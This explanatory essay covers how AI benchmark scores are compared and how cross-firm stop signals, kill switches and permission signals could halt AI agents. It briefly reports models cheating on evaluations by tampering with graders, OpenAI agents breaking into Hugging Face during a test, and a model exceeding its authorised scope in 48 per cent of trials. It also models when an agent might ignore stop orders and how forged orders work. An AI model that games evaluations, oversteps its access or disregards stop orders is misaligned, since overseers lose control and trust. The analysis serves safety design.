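To compare two models' scores, both models need to face the same tasks. Anthropic corrected its Opus 4.6 card by changing "OSWorld", a test of computer use, to "OSWorld-Verified", a revised version of that test. Without the correction, readers might have compared Anthropic's figure with results on the older version. Tests also change after a card comes out. In September 2026, OpenAI updated some of its alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions to the card's appendix. Having one model's results on both versions helps readers judge how much of the difference between its score and an older model's comes from the change in the test.

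Scores also depend on the harness, the software that presents tasks to a model, gives it tools and manages what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules players have to work out for themselves. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a second harness, which used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the score as 99 per cent.

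Both results are genuine. A customer who will use OpenAI's features may care more about the higher one, while the standard harness allows a fair comparison between competing models. Mixing the two can mislead readers. If Birch's model scored 70 per cent with the standard harness, it would be ahead of Astra on that harness, but a table that listed it beside Astra's 99.9 per cent would make it look far behind.

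Another condition is that both models get the same number of attempts and the same resources. A model that solves a task 40 per cent of the time will solve it at least once in five independent attempts 92 per cent of the time, since

1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92.

A developer that reports the best of five attempts can more than double its score. Limits on how much text a model may process, counted in tokens (short pieces of text), can also affect scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 first stated that the model had a limit of one million tokens in one test. Six days after publication, Anthropic corrected this to say that there was no limit. Anyone who had repeated the test with the limit first stated might have got a lower score without knowing why.

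Evaluators must also agree on what counts as success, which is difficult when a model cheats, for instance by finding the answers or tampering with the program that grades it. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take a skilled person four hours. It passes honestly in 40, passes by cheating in 20 and fails in 40.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count it as success | 60 out of 100, or 60% |
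| Count it as failure | 40 out of 100, or 40% |
| Leave those attempts out | 40 out of 80, or 50% |

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In the example, the model's time horizon could be above, below or exactly four hours, depending on how evaluators treat the cheating. In June 2026, METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but did not consider them robust.

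Tests that a developer builds for itself are the hardest to compare. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI created an evaluation of whether a model will exceed its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. This suggests progress at OpenAI, although OpenAI states that GPT-5.6 Sol ran without its production safeguards and does not say whether Astra did too. Customers cannot use the result to compare Astra with Claude or Gemini, because no other firm has published a score on that test.

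### The rise and fall of a coding test

SWE-bench Verified shows how a test can become a convention and later lose that position. University researchers created the original SWE-bench in 2023 from 2,294 real problems in 12 open-source projects. A model has to change a project's code so that it passes the project's tests. Some of the problems were too vague to solve or had unfair tests, so in August 2024 OpenAI and the researchers published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that software developers had checked.

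Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were soon all quoting scores on the same test when they released models, without needing to agree to do so. Customers wanted to compare new models with old ones, and if a firm had left out the usual score, people might have suspected it was low. Each new result made the test more useful for later comparisons.

But the firms converged more on which test to use than on how to run it. In February 2025 Anthropic used the 489 problems that worked on its own computers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 63.7 per cent of them in the ordinary way, and 70.3 per cent when it made several attempts at each and other software picked the most promising. Two months later OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 on 477 problems, and it scored 54.6 per cent. OpenAI noted that counting the test's other 23 problems as failures would lower the score to 52.1 per cent. Both firms disclosed these choices, but in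 notes that readers of a bar chart could easily miss.

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. It had examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4 per cent) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so a rising score might reflect memorised answers rather than better programming.

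A firm that abandons a convention on its own is usually at a disadvantage, because it can no longer show how it compares with firms that still follow it. It can also appear to be hiding a poor result. When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it reduced both problems by publishing its evidence against the test. Rivals could see that the test was faulty and that customers now had reason to discount any firm's score on it. OpenAI had also helped to create the test, so its criticism carried more weight than a newcomer's would have.

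The audit gave developers a shared reason to stop using the flawed test, but firms couldn't learn from it alone which test their rivals would use next. If developers choose different replacements, customers may temporarily find it harder to compare coding models than when everyone used the flawed test.

### Agreeing on how to test

Firms could start using SWE-bench after seeing it in each other's announcements, as they had copied system cards, but they can't copy details that their rivals don't publish. Outsiders also can't test an unreleased model without its owner's permission. Shared software, negotiation and law have brought progress on these problems.

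Inspect is the main example of shared software. The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, released it for free in May 2024. An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts: a set of tasks, a procedure for attempting them and a rule for scoring the result. Two laboratories that run the same version with the same settings will match on all three. They can also record the number of attempts and the token limit in the file. Neither has to consult the other, so Inspect can spread by imitation like any other published specification. However, a scoring rule can miss a new way of cheating, and evaluators who review what the model did may disagree about whether a clever shortcut broke the rules.

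Government evaluators have dealt with such differences by testing together. In November 2024, several countries and the EU formed a network of national AI institutes. In the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, performance in several languages, and how often it made things up when answering from a given text. The network later ran exercises on more languages and on AI agents. The exercises were meant to improve the institutes' methods rather than to rank models. By comparing their results on the same test, institutes can find out which settings change the score.

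Such joint exercises are easier with an open-weight model like Llama than with one that exists only on its developer's computers. California's law requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require them to use any. Illinois requires audits. New York has set up a centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review developers' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers.

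Developers have also begun to offer access voluntarily. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, whose first proposal was that AI companies should have evaluators from outside organisations working inside them. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman then publicly promised that OpenAI would do the same.

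As with MCP, one firm moved first and a rival publicly followed. But MCP came with a specification that others could adopt unchanged, while a promise to admit evaluators does not specify who chooses them, which models they may examine and when, or what they may publish. If Anthropic's evaluators could study a model during training and OpenAI's could study one only shortly before release, both firms would have kept their promises, but the evaluators might reach different conclusions about two equally dangerous models.

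## Shutdown signals that an unfamiliar agent can recognise

An AI agent that works in other firms' systems may have to stop for someone who neither built it nor owns it. Suppose Alder's agent is placing orders in a warehouse system that Birch runs, and the line "ALL STOP" appears in a log that every agent in the system can read. Birch's safety staff wrote it because the orders are sending forklifts into an aisle where people are working. Alder's agent has never dealt with Birch before. Four things have to happen for the line to work:

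1. The agent notices it.
2. The agent reads it as an order to stop that applies to itself.
3. The agent believes that the sender has the authority to stop it.
4. The agent complies.

Conventions can help with noticing, reading and authority, while compliance depends on how the developer trained the agent and what controls surround it.

An agent that reads the log only at the start of a job will miss the line. Another agent may see the line but mistake it for a message to the forklifts or a record of a stop that is already over. Language models similarly interpret the same lamp in opposite ways.

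### Stop signals already in use

Industrial machines have a red emergency-stop button on a yellow background. The international standard for these buttons, ISO 13850, requires these colours, as do an American and a European standard, according to the trade magazine In Compliance. The American standard also reserves the combination for emergency stops. If some red and yellow buttons opened doors, people would have to read the label before pressing one. ISO 13850 advises against any text or symbols on the button or its background, according to IDEC, which makes such switches. Leuze, another manufacturer, says the aim is a device that people recognise "without thinking". People should also be able to recognise the button when its lamp isn't working. DGUV's *IFA position on active and inactive emergency stop devices* notes that an active button has to be red whether or not its light is on.

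The button's colours help the person who presses it. The machine doesn't have to interpret the signal, because its maker wired the button to its controls. It also doesn't check who pressed the button, since anyone close enough to press it may be close enough to get hurt. An AI agent on a network, however, has to interpret the signals it receives, and the sender could be anywhere.

Operating systems have stop signals for software. On Linux and similar systems, signal 15 (SIGTERM) asks a program to end, and the program can save its work first or ignore the request. Signal 9 (SIGKILL) makes the operating system end the program, which cannot prevent it. Emergency stops on machines also vary, with some cutting the power at once and others bringing the machine to a controlled stop first. The meaning of the number 15 is purely conventional, but every programmer can look it up. The operating system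 also limits who can send these signals, since ordinary users can signal only the programs that run under their own account. Birch therefore cannot use them to stop Alder's agent, because it has no account on the other firm's computers.

Stock exchanges can halt trading by firms that have no other connection with each other. During most of the trading day, American exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. The exchanges used the 15-minute halt four times in March 2020. Every trading firm knows the rules beforehand and can watch the index, so a halt is close to common knowledge. A trading program that didn't understand the halt still couldn't trade, because the exchange would not match its orders.

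| Signal | How the receiver notices it | Why it means "stop" | Why the receiver accepts the sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency-stop button | Wiring to the machine's controls | The maker built it that way | Anyone who can reach the button may press it |
| SIGTERM | The operating system interrupts the program | Published list of signals | The operating system checks the sender's account |
| Trading halt | The exchange announces it and stops matching orders | Published rules | Only the exchange controls its own market |
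| Robots.txt | The crawler has to fetch a file | Published format | Only someone who controls the website can put the file there |

### Robots.txt and AI crawlers

Robots.txt is the closest existing equivalent to a stop signal for unfamiliar software. Crawlers are programs that visit websites automatically, for instance to index pages for a search engine or collect text for training AI models. In 1994 Martijn Koster, who ran a website that crawlers were overwhelming, proposed that each site keep a file called robots.txt at a fixed address, listing the pages crawlers should avoid. The line "Disallow: /" asks them to stay away from the whole site. *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, a workshop paper, describes how search engines adopted the idea and made it a de facto standard for more than 20 years. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's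 technical standards, turned it into a proposed standard, RFC 9309, in 2022.

IETF's *Robots Exclusion Protocol* only asks crawlers to honour a site's rules, and it warns that these rules "are not a form of access authorization". Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, measured how often crawlers comply. In early 2025 they put increasingly strict versions of robots.txt on a busy university website for two weeks each. The first asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, the next limited most of them to one section, and the last told most of them to keep out entirely. The table shows the share of each AI crawler's requests that obeyed the last two versions. Fetching robots.txt always counted as obeying.

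| Crawler | Developer | Developer promised to obey | One section only | Keep out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Yes | 13% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 0% | 3% |

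A total ban may have been easier for OpenAI's crawlers to follow than a partial one, or the crawlers may have been slow to react, since the total ban came last. Across all kinds of crawler, compliance fell as the rules became stricter, from an average of 62 per cent for the delay to 26 per cent for the total ban. These figures are more than a year old, and some of the requests that broke the rules may have come from impostors, because a crawler can identify itself by any name.

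Many crawlers failed at the first step, detecting the signal. During the total ban, 15 of 47 never fetched the file. On three other sites that Kim and colleagues studied, fewer than 40 per cent of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file again within a week. An agent that has to look for a stop signal won't detect it until its next check, so a website owner who changes the file in an emergency may wait days before a well-behaved crawler detects the change.

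### Proposals for stopping AI agents

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act doesn't specify what this control should look like. It gives Alder's staff a way to stop Alder's system, but it doesn't give Birch a signal that Alder's agent would recognise.

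As of mid-November 2026, no standards body appears to have adopted a stop signal for agents from different firms. The nearest equivalents are in two protocols that many developers already share. A2A has a message for cancelling a task and MCP has one for cancelling a request, but both are meant for a party withdrawing work it requested. Birch never asked Alder's agent to do anything, so it has no task or request to cancel.

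In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on standards for agents. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three aims: to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. None is specifically about stopping agents, although NIST also asked for comments on how agents should prove their identity and permissions. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress on 15 September, would have NIST develop standards for controlling agents. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* describes this bill and two others on emergency shutdown, and reports that on 16 September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill for an AI emergency button.

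These bills don't specify who may order a shutdown. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT should decide when a firm buys software with AI built in. Birch's safety staff are neither, but they are the ones who can see the people in the aisle.

Several people have submitted drafts on the subject to the IETF, but anyone can do so, and a draft carries no official approval. *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* (Abak, 2026) covers stop orders that cross from one organisation to another. It requires records to distinguish between deciding on a stop, sending the order, receiving it, applying it, and seeing the activity end, since evidence of one step doesn't prove the next. It leaves the meaning of "stop" to others. *Agent Identity, Trust and Lifecycle Protocol (AITLP)* (Larsson,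 2026) gives more detailed rules, but for agents within one organisation. For example, an agent that shows two warning signs within 60 seconds must be suspended at once, until the person or agent responsible for it authorises it to resume.

KILLSWITCH.md (2026) calls itself an open standard and imitates AGENTS.md, the agreed file name for instructions to coding agents. Its file sets limits on cost and errors, with three responses: slow down, pause and stop. A fixed file name is easy for rivals to copy, and an agent that recognises the name can find the file. But the agent reads the file when it starts, so the file can't deliver an order halfway through a job.

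Even a successful stop may leave earlier instructions in force. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has already sent a payment order to another system. After the agent stops, somebody still has to find out whether the payment went through. In the warehouse, the forklifts may keep carrying out orders that Alder's agent placed a minute before it halted.

### One agent and an ambiguous order

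Without an agreed signal, Alder's agent has to decide what to do about "ALL STOP" while unsure what it means. Let p be the probability that the line is a real order meant for the agent, F the cost of a needless halt, and M the cost of missing a real order. Halting costs (1 − p)F on average and carrying on costs pM, so the agent should halt if

p > F/(F + M).

If F is 1 and M is 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2 per cent, so the agent should halt even if it thinks the line is probably a test. The formula has the same form as the L/(1 + L) threshold for a risky joint move, but here the unusual action, halting, does little harm if it is a mistake, so a little evidence is enough.

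The threshold is higher where interruptions do more harm. If the agent were running a hospital's patient alarms, F might be as large as M, and the agent should then halt only if the order is more likely to be real than not. The agent can often lower the threshold by pausing instead of shutting down. If a pause long enough to ask Birch does 0.1 units of harm, the agent should pause whenever the probability that the order is real is above 0.2 per cent.

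The answer also depends on how much weight an agent gives to harm outside its own company. Alder pays for its agent's idle time, while the people in danger work for Birch. An agent that gave harm to outsiders a tenth of its full weight would treat M as 5 and stop only if p exceeded 17 per cent. Two developers could therefore agree on what "ALL STOP" means and still have agents that respond differently to the same doubtful message.

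### Forged orders and keys

An agent that halts whenever a stop order has at least a 2 per cent chance of being real is easy to sabotage. Suppose Alder's agent sees 100 lines in a year that look like stop orders, of which five are real and 95 are tests, mistakes or orders for someone else. Count each needless halt as a loss of 1 and each missed order as a loss of 50. Each line has a 5 per cent chance of being real, so the agent halts every time, for a total loss of 95. If a competitor adds 400 forgeries, only 1 per cent of the lines are real. Halting every time would then lose 495, while ignoring every line would lose 250, so the agent should ignore them all, including the five real orders.

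Forgers can also raise F, the harm from a needless halt, by choosing when to strike. If they strike during the busiest hour of the year, when F is 5, the threshold rises to 9 per cent, and even the original 5 per cent falls below it. For an agent that guards against intruders, a forged stop order might be the first step of a break-in, so a needless halt could do more harm than missing a real order.

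The usual defence is a digital signature. The sender keeps a private key, a secret number, and uses it to sign each order. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the order came from the holder of the private key and that nobody has changed it. If forgers can't sign, a signed order is almost certainly real, and the agent can safely ignore any order without a valid signature. Each order should also carry a time and a unique number, or an attacker could record a real order and resend it later.

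But a valid signature doesn't show that the signer has any authority. A forger can generate a pair of keys in a second and use them to produce valid signatures. Alder's agent has to know beforehand which public key belongs to Birch's safety staff, what that key entitles them to stop, and how to check whether it has been stolen. IETF's *Agent Identity Protocol* (2026), another draft, would have every agent register its keys in a central registry and sign everything it does. That would show whose key it is, provided that all the developers trust the same registry. Web browser makers similarly build in a list of organisations that vouch for websites' keys.

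Salience can't replace this agreement. Two agents from rival developers may both work out that "ALL STOP" means stop, but a forger can work that out too and use it to fake an order. An agent could guess where to look for a public key, such as a standard address on Birch's website, and use the key to check that an order came from Birch. The agent would still need some earlier rule that the owner of a warehouse system may halt other firms' agents inside it.

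### Permission that runs out

An operator can send an agent permission to continue, instead of an order to stop, and have it halt when the permission runs out. Some trains work this way and brake automatically if the driver lets go of a pedal or handle.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a shutdown system that the firm announced in November 2026 for its research computers. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that when a research job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission. If Control Room fails, the software refuses every request. The refusals can take up to 35 seconds to begin, because the system stores the results of recent checks to avoid checking each time.

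The two designs fail in opposite ways.

| | Stop signal | Permission signal |
|---|---|---|
| Needed in advance | A shared meaning, a channel and a recognised sender | The same, plus a renewal schedule and an agent built to wait for renewals |
| A message gets lost | The agent runs on through an emergency | The agent may halt needlessly |
| Somebody forges a message | The agent halts needlessly | The agent runs when it should stop |
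| Somebody blocks the channel | The agent can't be stopped | The agent halts |

Permission has to arrive continually, so lost messages matter more often. If an agent needs a new permission every minute and one message in 100 goes missing, it will halt needlessly about 14 times a day. If each permission instead lasts three minutes and the operator still renews it every minute, the agent halts needlessly only when three renewals in a row go missing, which happens about once in two years if losses are independent. However, the agent may then run for up to three minutes after the operator decides to stop it. A long outage would still halt the agent, and an attacker could halt it by blocking the channel, even without a stolen key.

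An unfamiliar agent won't wait for a permission that its developer never told it about, but Birch can still stop it by controlling something it needs. If Alder's agent has to renew a pass every few minutes to use the warehouse system, Birch can shut it out by refusing the next renewal. This works even if the agent doesn't recognise or trust the refusal, just as closing an exchange stops a trading program from trading there. Jason Rebholz, who runs a firm that monitors agents, gave IT Brew similar advice about controlling your own agents and keeping other people's out of your systems. Refusing a pass stops the agent only inside Birch's system, and it works only if Birch set up the passes before the emergency.

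### Agents that must halt together

One agent's halt may achieve nothing by itself. The people in the warehouse aisle remain in danger until every agent stops sending forklifts there. If a lone halt just costs F, an agent has to consider both p, the probability that the order is real, and q, the probability that all the others will halt if it is. Halting is worthwhile if

pq > F/(F + M).

With F at 1, M at 50 and p at 5 per cent, q has to exceed 39.2 per cent. It easily does when there is only one other agent and that agent usually obeys. But if there are nine others and each independently halts nine times out of ten, all nine halt only 38.7 per cent of the time, so Alder's agent should carry on. The others can reason the same way, so they may all carry on even if the order would be clear enough to stop any one of them alone.

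Halting alone can also do harm. Suppose two trading agents are selling the same falling asset and driving its price down further. If both stop, each is 50 better off than if it had gone on selling. If only one stops, it is 100 worse off, because it still holds the asset while the other keeps pushing the price down. Even if an agent is certain that a stop order is real, it should obey only if it is more than 67 per cent sure that the other will obey too. This is the L/(1 + L) threshold with L equal to 2. As in the electronic mail game, private messages may not make the agents sure enough of each other. A market-wide halt avoids the problem because the exchange stops everyone at once, in public.

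Operators can make the same mistake as the agents if they treat one reply as proof that everyone has stopped. Abak's draft therefore requires a separate record for each agent that an order should reach. Sato's draft proposes a system in which agents and the agents they start form a tree, and one decision stops the whole tree. This works when all the agents descend from a single starting point, but Alder's and Cedar's agents entered the warehouse independently, so no such tree contains both.

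A permission with a fixed expiry time can help agents stop together. If Alder's and Cedar's agents both hold permission until noon, and each knows that the other does, they can halt at the same time without any message, to within the difference between their clocks. If Birch sends each agent a separate renewal, one renewal may arrive and the other get lost, so that only one agent stops. Birch could instead publish the expiry time in a single record that both agents must read before each action.

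Where possible, engineers avoid the need for such coordination by making it safe for one agent to stop alone. Machine designers must decide how much of a production line each emergency button stops, which ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015) calls its span of control. Leuze gives the usual rule that a stop must cover the entire machine unless stopping all of it would cause hazards. If one agent fills a tank and another drains it, stopping only the second could flood the building. A valve that closes automatically whenever the drain stops removes that danger, regardless of what either agent believes about the other.
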